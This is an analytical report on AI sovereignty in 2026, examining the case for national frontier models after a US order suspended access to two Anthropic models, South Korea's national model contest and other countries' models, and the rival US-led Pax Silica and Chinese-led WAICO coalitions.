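Bardella stated the most popular conclusion, that nations without their own models would depend more and more on other powers' choices. The reasoning behind it has three premises.

1. A foreign government can cut off access to a frontier model at short notice.
2. When that happens, there is no adequate substitute.
3. The loss is grave.
4. Therefore a country should build a frontier model at home.

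The first premise is true. A court may yet decide that Lutnick exceeded his powers, but a court cannot rule within 90 minutes. OpenAI is exposed too. On 26 June, at the US government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government.

The second premise is false for most users. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5's safeguards block a request, stayed available throughout. A bank that used Fable 5 to summarise contracts could have switched to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same evening. The premise is much stronger for cyber defenders, since no other model matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* finds that no British model could compete with either suspended model and that the gap will not close quickly.

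However, the best substitutes were also American. Opus 4.8 was available because Washington had chosen not to restrict it, and a broader order could have removed both it and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.7's availability did not depend on Washington's choice, but many governments would hesitate to use a Chinese model for security work. Lord Tarassenko, who advises Britain's Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models either. The second premise is therefore more plausible if it means that no adequate substitute was available outside American and Chinese control.

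The third premise is better as a forecast than as a description of this case. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days before the suspension. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals were piloting it, but none of the politicians Rennolds quotes named a service that had failed without it. The loss was more serious for cyber defenders, because attackers kept working throughout the 18 days. If hospitals and railways come to depend on such a model over several years, a sudden withdrawal could do real damage.

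Even if all three premises were true, the argument would still need a fourth, that a domestic model would be safe from foreign interference. Such a model would almost certainly run on American chips. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement that still formally applies to the most advanced chips, although the Trump administration does not enforce the 2025 rule on AI exports. But a refusal to sell chips would take effect much more slowly than Lutnick's letter did, because installed chips keep running. A French model in a French data centre would have survived the June order and fallen behind only later. A domestic model would therefore give a country valuable time without making it independent.

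It would also have to be good enough. According to DW, the economist Clemens Fuest says the United States controls 75% of the world's AI infrastructure, more than fifteen times Europe's share. Tarassenko said that the Turing Institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A model trained at that price could well be useful, but it is very unlikely to replace Mythos 5. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who would rather Europe developed smaller, more efficient models. If those models lag by only a few percentage points, she doubts that closing the gap is worth a race.

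The French AI and Digital Council makes the best case for building anyway. It argues that giving up model development to focus only on applications is risky, because Europe's reliance on American and Chinese models leaves it exposed when access to the latest cybersecurity models is cut off. It also warns that France is falling behind in the competition for AI researchers because few jobs there involve frontier work. These are good arguments for keeping a serious research team and some compute for it, but they do not show that every country needs a frontier model. Some of those who want one propose pooling compute to share the cost.

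Carney's conclusion requires less and has better support. If users can lose access to an AI model, they should have an alternative ready, whoever built it. A ministry could require its suppliers to show that they can switch models, as Spencer Fane advises companies to do, and keep an open-weight model on its own machines for work that cannot stop. Using several suppliers that are all American would protect the ministry if one went bankrupt or raised its prices, but not if another letter like the one behind the June suspension arrived.

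A government could also cut off access to a domestic model. In the same Lords debate, one peer wanted the AI Security Institute to have statutory power to delay or block dangerous models in Britain. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. A British company using a British model would be protected from US orders but could still lose access if the British government ordered it. That may be acceptable under the European and Chinese meanings, since the authority would be domestic. Under the open-source meaning, the user would be no more sovereign than before.

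### Which meanings are compatible

The five meanings form ten pairs, and in four of them the two claims conflict when they concern the same model or data.

State authority in the Chinese sense conflicts with open-source freedom. Lutnick could stop Fable 5 because Anthropic had kept control of the parameters. A government that insists on being able to withdraw a model cannot let everyone download it. China's draft avoids the conflict for now by granting automatic licences for open releases.

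Indigenous authority and open-source freedom are incompatible when applied to the same recordings, because a people cannot keep a veto over how others use its data and also license it for any purpose. The two can coexist if open models leave out whatever a people chooses to withhold.

State authority also conflicts with Indigenous authority wherever a government claims the final say over all data in its territory. A state can resolve the conflict by limiting its claim, as Canada has begun to do.

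The Chinese and European meanings both let a state regulate within its own territory, but they conflict across borders. If a supplier's government claims full control over exports, the supplier's foreign customers cannot be free from that government's power to cut off their service. Anthropic could not obey Lutnick and also guarantee service to the EU. Europeans can avoid this conflict only for services where they have another supplier.

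The other six pairs are compatible, some with conditions. Domestic compute suits both the Chinese government's pursuit of self-reliance and the European wish for alternatives. It fits open source particularly well, because open weights are of little use without machines to run them, and a national data centre needs a model that nobody can withdraw. Open source also gives European buyers more choice, although EuroStack's ownership test would still exclude some American companies that offer open models. An Indigenous people can accept a national data centre if it has consented to the site and to any use of its data. European governments could also require consent to the use of Indigenous data in their AI contracts without giving up any of their own aims.

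## National AI models: what has been built and what it depends on

Several countries already have national models of the kind politicians called for after the June suspension. South Korean, Swiss, Indian, French and Canadian developers have released language models that they or their governments present as sovereign. The label can cover both a model trained from scratch on state-funded chips and a downloaded Chinese model with some local fine-tuning. South Korea's government tried to apply it more strictly, so it had to decide publicly how much of a model a Korean company must build itself.

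### South Korea's competition

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest to develop national AI models in June 2025. The ministry wanted to reduce technological, cultural, economic and security dependence on global models, according to MLex's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage advance* (2026). Its target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It chose five teams, gave them access to Nvidia chips and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained.

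Two teams were eliminated from the national AI foundation model competition in January 2026. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that evaluators awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert opinion and 25 for users' experience, and that LG AI Research led with 90.2. NC AI failed on the benchmarks, and the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for lack of originality.

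Naver's entry could process images and sound as well as text. Such a model needs encoders, which turn pictures or recordings into numbers the language model can use. Naver had taken weights (parameters) from the image encoder of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and fine-tuned them, according to Digital Today's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*.

The ministry judged originality by technical, policy and ethical tests. To pass the technical test, a team had to train its model from beginning to end with its own architecture, data and methods, though it could use open-source tools. The policy test required that no outside licence limit control of the model, and the ethical test required transparency and compliance with open-source licences. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, said that Naver had no licensing problem. Naver failed the technical test because it had not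 trained its model from fresh weights on its own data, and it accepted the decision. Critics had also accused Upstage and SK Telecom of borrowing, but the ministry found nothing serious enough to disqualify them.

Ryu justified the ruling by saying that the project exists to give Korean companies the experience of designing a model from the start. A team that borrows an encoder has not learned to build one, so the rule suits a training scheme, and "sovereign" here mostly means that a company has shown it can build a model itself. The ruling makes little sense as protection from foreign interference, because Naver had downloaded the encoder under an open licence, and an open-source advocate would call Naver sovereign over it.

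### The best score and the change of plan

A start-up, Motif Technologies, filled the vacant place. In August its model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and other abilities. Upstage's model scored 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. The ministry said that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, but eliminated the company the same day (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

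Ryu explained that Motif had done less well on usability and practical application. The company objected and asked for the detailed scores (Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry then published them. SK Telecom had 70.6 points, Upstage 69.9, LG 69.0 and Motif 65.8 (Kim (2026)). The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. That weighting is defensible for choosing the model Korean offices would most like to use, but it fits badly with a target defined by the performance of the world's leading models.

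The ministry already doubted the target. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that on the day of the August results, the ministry talked of restructuring the project because frontier models were evolving too quickly. In October the ministry announced a second, much larger programme (Nam, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 2026). From March 2027 the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) as a shareholder, perhaps in a single company that pools the country's best developers. Private investors must match the sum. The original contest will continue, with more emphasis on industrial uses, and the ministry expects to pick its two finalists in February 2027.

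Of the 4.7 trillion won in public money for Korea's effort to build its own frontier model, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 Nvidia chips and the rest is for training data. So 83% of the money would buy American hardware. The aim has also become more modest in one respect, since Nam says the new model is meant to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models.

Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, criticized the ministry's explanation that the AI landscape had changed. American and Chinese models were already advancing when the contest began, he wrote, and "what was lacking was our strategy" (Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). His criticism has merit, because a target set as a percentage of other models' performance rises whenever those models improve, and the ministry could have foreseen that in 2025.

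### Switzerland, India, France and Canada

Other countries have taken different routes. The table gives one leading example from each.

| Model | Who pays | Training chips | Starting point | What users can download | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | SK Telecom and the state | Nvidia B200 | From scratch | Weights | Korean, English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Public institutions | Nvidia GH200 | From scratch | Weights, code and the means to rebuild the data | More than 1,000 |
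| Sarvam 105B (India) | Sarvam AI and the state | Nvidia H100 | From scratch | Weights | 22 Indian languages and English |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | Private investors | Nvidia H200 | From scratch | Weights | Dozens |
| Command A (Canada) | Private investors | Nvidia H100 | From scratch | Weights, for non-commercial use | 23 |

Apertus comes closest to what open-source advocates want. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the national supercomputing centre, trained it on the centre's machine in Lugano, and released it in September 2025. They published the weights and code, documented the training data, and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. Apertus also passes the location and operator tests for national compute. Its weakness is capability, and its developers compared it mainly with other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which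 was over a year old by then.

India's government chose the start-up Sarvam AI in April 2025 to build a national model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia chips. The first model Sarvam released after that, Sarvam-M, was adapted from Mistral Small, a French model. Sarvam followed it in 2026 with a 105-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. India also funds BharatGen, a university-led group that builds models for Indian languages. The Indian programme best fits the national-capacity meaning of digital sovereignty, because much of the state's help is computing time provided in India.

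Mistral is a commercial supplier whose selling point is independence from the United States. Customers can run its open-weight models on their own machines, even offline, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*. In September 2025, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a $2 billion investment that valued Mistral at $14 billion. Mistral fits the European meaning of digital sovereignty well because it gives a ministry one more supplier to choose from. It fits the open-source meaning only for customers who download a model instead of using Mistral's servers.

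In 2024 the founder of Germany's Aleph Alpha concluded that having a European language model was not enough to make a business. In April 2026 Canada's Cohere announced a partnership with Aleph Alpha. Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised $600 million in future financing and will lead Cohere's next investment round. Schwarz owns the Lidl supermarkets and STACKIT, one of the four suppliers that the European Commission had just chosen for its sovereign cloud contract. Schwarz could therefore offer German ministries a Canadian model in a German data centre.

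Canada and Germany can both call the result sovereign if sovereignty means freedom to choose, but if it means having the final say, at most one of them can have it over any given decision. A Canadian court could issue orders to Cohere, as one did to OVH. Cohere also plans to buy much of its Canadian computing from CoreWeave, an American company.

None of these models is at the frontier. All the Swiss, Indian, French and Canadian models in the index scored below 47, assuming Motif 3 was the best model from outside the United States and China in August.

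### Training from scratch or adapting

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters and adjusts them as the model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A developer who adapts an existing model starts with someone else's trained parameters and continues training on a much smaller amount of local text. The computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters the model uses for each token.

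SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough estimate of what the model's main training phase would cost. The model has 688 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for any one token. The company planned to use 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, or some 860,000 chip-hours, for the first and largest phase of training, on 8.2 trillion tokens. According to Ahn (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* ("120 billion won of chip support for three 'national AI' teams"), the ministry puts the rent of about 1,000 such chips for six months at 40 billion won per team. That is a little under $7 per chip-hour, so this phase would cost about $6 million. Salaries, failed experiments, data and later training would add a great deal.

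Training a finished model of the same design on a further 100 billion tokens of Korean would take 1.2% as many tokens as training one from scratch, so the computing would cost about $70,000. A government that only wants better Korean in its tax office would need a good reason to pay for training from scratch.

One possible reason is control over what the model has learned, since an adapted model inherits most of the original's knowledge and biases. The adapted model's developer must also accept the original's licence and rely on Alibaba or Mistral to release a better version to build on.

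Training from scratch removes some of these dependencies, but fewer than the phrase suggests. The weights of SK Telecom's model are original in the ministry's sense, although much of what shaped them came from abroad. The first stage of training included about 3.7 trillion tokens from the English web and 1.1 trillion from the Korean web. The largest source of the English text was a collection that Nvidia had compiled and filtered. SK Telecom used stronger open-source models, along with its own, to write some of the synthetic training text, and it took important parts of the design from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It hides e-mail addresses and phone numbers in the text it collects itself, but relies on the publishers of public datasets to have hidden them in theirs.

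Upstage copied 5.69 billion of Solar Open 2's parameters, 2.3% of the total, from its own previous model. In a test on a slightly smaller model, this let training reach a given level of accuracy with 12.6 billion tokens instead of 21.5 billion, according to Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). That is a saving of 41%, but the comparison covers only the very beginning of training. The 8.9 billion tokens saved are less than 0.1% of the roughly 12 trillion on which Upstage trained the full model. The gap was still widening when the comparison ended, so the eventual saving may be larger.

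### Do national models serve their languages better?

A national developer can design a model for its own language, starting with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. A tokenizer designed mainly for English cuts Korean into many small pieces. Upstage reports that foreign developers' tokenizers use 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as its own for the same Korean text. At the same price per token, a hospital could therefore pay nearly twice as much to process its records with a foreign model. An adapter can't easily fix this, because the model's parameters were trained on the original tokenizer's tokens.

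The evidence on quality is less favourable. Upstage says that Solar Open 2 has the highest average on Korean benchmarks of any model it compared, but the comparison used faster, cheaper versions of closed models and left out the most capable ones. Seo (2026) reports in *'국산 vs 외산'* ("Domestic vs foreign") that researchers at Seoul National University tested Korean and foreign models on 9,396 questions in Korean, and foreign models came first in all seven areas. The best foreign model led the best Korean one by 3.7 percentage points in basic science and by 23.6 in common sense and reasoning from context, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93.4%.

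That second gap counts against the view that local developers must understand local life better. But the researchers tested older Korean models, such as SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 and LG's EXAONE 4.0, and not the much larger August competition entries. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters to EXAONE 4.0's 32 billion, followed instructions better than every other model tested, including far more expensive ones.

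### The case for building them anyway

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the national foundation model project is worth continuing, because companies and public bodies will probably use a frontier-level Korean model instead once one exists (Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). His argument applies at least as well to foreign models that already exist. Airbnb chose the Chinese model Qwen for reasons other than its nationality, and a Korean company likewise has little reason to choose A.X K2 just because it is Korean if a better model costs the same.

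The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replies that industry does not need a massive frontier model for everything, and that it needs models suited to each field in cost, speed, security and specialisation. He is right that a factory can sort maintenance reports without the world's best model. But the factory could also get a small model by adapting a foreign one, for a fraction of the price of building one from scratch. To justify a national model, Bae needs to show a benefit that adaptation would not bring.

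Actual use would be good evidence of such a benefit, and some national models are in use. The ministry praised SK Telecom for large-scale commercial deployments and Upstage for putting its model, Solar, into the internet portal Daum. These examples show that the companies can distribute their models, but people who use Solar on Daum haven't necessarily chosen it over ChatGPT. ASML agreed to use Mistral's AI in its products and research, though it had just become a leading investor in Mistral. Better evidence would be a hospital or bank with no stake in the developer that tried several models and kept the national one.

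Public trust might justify accepting somewhat weaker performance. A Swiss court that must explain how it handles documents can inspect far more of Apertus than of any closed American model. The Korean models are less open to inspection because their developers release the weights without all the training data. Trust also depends on having people who can inspect the models. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) observes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

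National models can improve a government's bargaining position, but only for tasks they can do. If an American supplier doubled its prices, a Korean ministry could credibly threaten to move its translation and letter-sorting to A.X K2. The same threat would fail for cyber defence, where losing access to Mythos 5 hurt most. Bae gives cybersecurity as one reason for the larger frontier programme, so he appears to accept that the existing models are no substitute there. For translation and letter-sorting, a ministry could also threaten to switch to a Chinese or French open-weight model, if it was willing to use one.

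Skills are the hardest benefit to gain by adapting an existing model. SK Telecom's engineers have trained a model of 688 billion parameters and published how they did it. Motif, with a small research staff, entered the contest late and produced the highest-scoring model from outside the two leading countries. Its engineers still have that knowledge even though the company was eliminated. However, Ryu admits that the contest created a stigma for the companies that lost, and this stigma makes it harder for them to attract customers and investors.

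This education has cost fairly little. Chips for the three remaining teams cost about 120 billion won (roughly $90 million) for half a year, while the new frontier programme would cost the government about forty times as much. The spending on chips is easy to defend as industrial training even if few people ever use the models. The frontier programme is a bet on a competitive product, and Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University reasonably wants the government to define the model's purpose and timeline first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

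### When a national model overrides a minority

A government that builds a model for the national language has to decide which languages count as national and who may supply the data. Both decisions can conflict with the authority that Indigenous peoples and other minorities claim over their languages.

South Korea's rules could conflict with a community's control over its own data. People on the island of Jeju have traditionally spoken Jejueo, which UNESCO lists as critically endangered and Korean officials have long treated as a dialect of Korean. Suppose islanders published recordings of their elders under a licence like Te Hiku's, which allowed only uses that benefit the community. If a developer trained a model on the recordings and honoured the licence, the islanders could restrict the model's use. But the ministry requires control of the model without any external licensing constraints.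 Read strictly, the rule that protects Korea from Alibaba's licence claims would also make the islanders' licence a reason to disqualify the model.

The developer could leave Jejueo out, which would respect the islanders' terms but leave them with a model that doesn't work in their language. Or it could use whatever Jejueo it finds elsewhere on the Korean web without asking. The ministry encourages the second option by insisting on data that a team has "secured independently", because a company can meet that requirement by collecting the data itself, even if the speakers never agreed.

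Apertus offers more control over the use of training data, but only website owners can opt out. Speakers of Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages, therefore cannot opt out as a group, although a Romansh newspaper can exclude its own site.

Exclusion can do harm too. Tran notes that national repositories can leave out minority knowledge. India's list of 22 languages, which comes from the constitution, includes Santali, which many Adivasi people speak, but omits Gondi and Bhili, which have millions of Adivasi speakers. Speakers of Santali and Gondi may have no say in whether a national model includes their language. India and South Korea already lend chips to companies that build national models. They could also lend some to institutions that such communities run themselves, which could then decide what to record, what to withhold and whether to offer the result to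 the national model.

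## Alliances led by the United States and China

Even national AI models depend on American chips and sometimes on Chinese designs, so governments that want more control over AI have practical reasons to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. Each country now leads a coalition they can join. The United States offers members its technology and a place in its supply chain, while China offers open models, training and a seat in a new international organisation. Both ask for something in return, and both describe membership as a way to become less dependent.

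### The American offer

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports programme. Groups of American companies propose packages that cover the whole AI stack, from chips and data centres to applications for hospitals or farms, and the government can support the sales with loans and guarantees. The packages must comply with American export controls. The executive order's wider aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

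At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people, and that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any nation. By this definition, a country can become sovereign by buying technology. This is plausible for chips, which the buyer keeps, but much less so for closed models. Nobody outside Anthropic owned a copy of Fable 5, so a ministry that paid for access would not have met the ownership part of Kratsios's definition.

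### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a coalition led by the US State Department that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. Seven governments signed its founding text on 12 December 2025. The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not contain the word "sovereignty", but it does say that economic security "requires reducing excessive dependencies", which is close to the Berlin Declaration's concern about undue reliance. The two declarations are concerned with different dependencies, though. The Pax Silica signatories do not name China, but they complain of overcapacity and unfair dumping, which are standard Western complaints about it.

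Members agree to cooperate on screening investments, coordinate against dumping, and protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". In exchange, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This is only a promise to try, in a non-binding text that sets no minimum supply, does not define a trusted partner, and has no procedure for a member that loses access.

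The coalition has grown quickly all the same.

| Date | Who signed the Declaration |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel |
| By late January 2026 | Qatar and the United Arab Emirates |
| February 2026 | India |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama |

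*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) puts the total after the June summit at 24, so four more had joined by then. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August. Canada attended the launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but has not joined. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) lists Canada's absence among the criticisms of the group.

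At the June summit, 35 governments, including the United States, signed a second text, on AI policy. They committed to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They also agreed to explore exporting AI technology jointly and to widen access to compute, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports. The commitment on regulation is the most demanding. The European and Chinese governments define sovereignty differently, but both include the right to regulate at home, which the signatories have promised to use sparingly.

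Members will probably also have to prove they are trustworthy. In February, the Emirati company G42, which is building Stargate UAE, announced an assurance framework designed for Pax Silica's compliance requirements.

On 15 November, ten members signed a further text in San Francisco. According to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), they agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and to work together to keep hostile actors from stealing or acquiring them. The signatories were the seven founders, Qatar, the Emirates and India. None of the governments that joined in June signed. The event was a "Founders Retreat", so the State Department may not have invited the other members, but the coalition now has an inner circle that excludes the EU.

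In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, a modest sum that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend on capital projects in about three hours. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The first project is a system for verifying cargo, starting in Panama. It would combine customs declarations and shipping records to identify risky shipments and speed up trusted ones. Customs decisions would stay under national law, but a system designed in Washington would influence which companies get their goods through quickly.

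Some people in member countries object to their country becoming part of the supply chain. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### India joins

India was not a founder of Pax Silica, and NE Global does not list it among the guests at the launch. It signed two months later, during the New Delhi summit. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Indian media presented Pax Silica mainly as a semiconductor grouping, although the State Department had always described it as more about AI. Some commentators called it a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. India has an obvious reason to want to belong to such a club, because its national AI programme rents out about 34,000 chips, most of them American.

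Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, reassured India at the signing that "we say no to weaponised dependency" (ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026)). Less than four months later, Indians lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Helberg could say that he had kept his word, since weaponising a dependency usually means using it to extract concessions, and Washington demanded nothing from India. That distinction would not have helped an Indian bank that relied on the model. India needed a promise of continued supply, which neither Helberg's remark nor the Declaration contains.

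### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. At the time, officials emphasised national sovereignty and equality, and said that each member could develop AI to suit its own circumstances, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). This applies the doctrine of cyber sovereignty to the organisation's members.

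In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". This summary does not mention sovereignty directly, but the Charter's principles include sovereign equality. The organisation's functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states.

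The 29 countries that first signed the treaty establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Eight more signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). This brought the total to 37, but in November a ministry spokesman said there were 38 founding members (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

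The spokesman also announced that China had ratified the agreement and said the country had taken the lead by doing so. He said China would now promote the organisation's "physical operation", so although WAICO has members and a host city, it is not yet doing much.

Tanner and colleagues report that speakers at a Brookings discussion in July saw WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments, and said it had no Western and few African participants. The remark about Africa is hard to reconcile with WAICO's ten African founders, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania have signed since. The criticism about commitments is more convincing. The same speakers observed that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

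### Comparing the two offers

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Chips, cloud services and mostly closed models, with some public finance | Open-weight models, training and work on common standards |
| Conditions | Export controls, protection of sensitive technology and, for signatories of the June statement, light regulation | None for existing open models. The draft export controls promise WAICO members easier terms for sharing technology |
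| Power to withdraw | Immediate for closed models, slower for chips | None over downloaded models, but considerable over APIs and future releases |
| Voice in decisions | Working groups, with no formal vote in the Declaration | Membership of a treaty organisation, whose voting rules the official summary does not give |

American technology is better than Chinese technology, but Washington can cut off access to it more easily. A Chinese model on a government's own servers would keep working after a break with Beijing, but it would probably run on American chips, because China cannot supply enough of its own.

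Governments do not have to join WAICO to use China's most useful offering, models such as Qwen that anyone can download. An Indonesian ministry could have downloaded Qwen before July 2026, and a Canadian one can do so today. Membership may matter more if China adopts its draft export controls. China could then offer members easier terms for running restricted models on their own servers, and could threaten to withdraw those terms.

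China formally offers its partners more say than the United States does. WAICO's members are parties to an agreement, while Pax Silica's members have signed statements at meetings that the State Department convenes. The San Francisco signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security, which may give members some influence. Formal equality in WAICO does not guarantee influence, however, since the organization has its headquarters in Shanghai and a member such as Togo will find it difficult to outvote or outspend China.

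### Did the June order weaken the American coalition?

The order of 12 June made no exception for Pax Silica members, and neither did Lutnick's partial restoration of Mythos 5 two weeks later. The order came ten days after Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. A partner that had relied on either the Declaration or the executive order to predict its access would have been wrong.

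Governments signed up nonetheless. The European Commission signed the Declaration for the EU on 25 June, while the order was still in force, and said that international cooperation would contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty" (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). Germany and the Netherlands joined at the same summit. Lithuania's foreign minister said in September that his country planned to join too (Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026)). In November Britain and India signed the San Francisco text, although the British government had reportedly been told there was "zero chance" of an exemption.

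The June signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because governments usually prepare such decisions for weeks and pulling out at the last moment would have caused a diplomatic incident. Lithuania's plans and the November signatures are better evidence, since those governments had months to reconsider. Even so, the text is not binding, so signing it was a small commitment. Pax Silica also deals largely with minerals, chips and factories, which the order did not affect. A Dutch minister could be furious about Fable 5 and still want Dutch chip-equipment makers inside the American supply chain.

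The damage is more visible in members' requests. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Cameron Kerry, one of those colleagues, had argued on 1 July that the embargo severely hurt the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. Participants also said that several companies were turning to Chinese models, or mixing them with American ones, where the American products were less accessible or affordable, though price may explain much of this shift.

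On this evidence, the United States did not lose any members because of the order, but the order weakened the case for joining. Governments still want American chips and access to the American market, but they now have a concrete reason to doubt that membership guarantees access to an American model. Purchases would be a better test of the order's effect than signatures. If ministries in member countries start to require a non-American fallback when they buy through the exports programme, the order will have changed the alliance more than the list of signatories suggests.

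### Members of both camps

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai and said he appreciated China's leadership. Kazakhstan borders China, and American export controls have held up its first supercomputer, so joining both coalitions makes sense. Membership in Pax Silica may help it get chips, and membership in WAICO has had no drawbacks so far.

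The two memberships could still conflict. Under the Declaration, Kazakhstan supports a "shared and trusted ecosystem" of AI developers and vendors, while WAICO is supposed to harmonise technical standards among members that include Russia and Iran. If American officials decided that a Kazakh data centre using Chinese standards was not trusted, Kazakhstan would have to choose or build two separate systems. Signing the San Francisco text would probably be awkward for Kazakhstan because the text is about keeping technology from hostile actors.

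India balances differently, by belonging both to Pax Silica's inner circle and to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping that includes China, Russia and Pakistan. That organisation's leaders have agreed to develop a partnership mechanism for AI "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. India can accept both groups' texts because neither requires it to do anything specific. Governments that do not want to depend on either power have also begun to form their own coalitions.

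### Sovereignty in UN and summit texts

At the United Nations, the countries invoking sovereignty have mostly been developing countries that want a say in AI governance. The General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote in 2024. The United States drafted one, on safe and trustworthy systems, and China drafted the other, on building capacity in developing countries. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

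On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In Xinhua's report of the vote, two groups described the resolution differently. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that developing countries must take a full part in shaping AI governance and that the process must follow the principles of sovereignty, fairness and transparency. Denmark, speaking for the EU, talked about shared knowledge and pooled experience. Iraq's use of "sovereignty" is closest to what Krasner calls international legal sovereignty, the standing to take part as an equal.

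The United States came to oppose the panel. When the Assembly approved its members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. This is also an argument from sovereignty, in the Westphalian sense of excluding outside authority. The United States used it to stay free of international rules, whereas the other side appealed to sovereignty to take part in making them.

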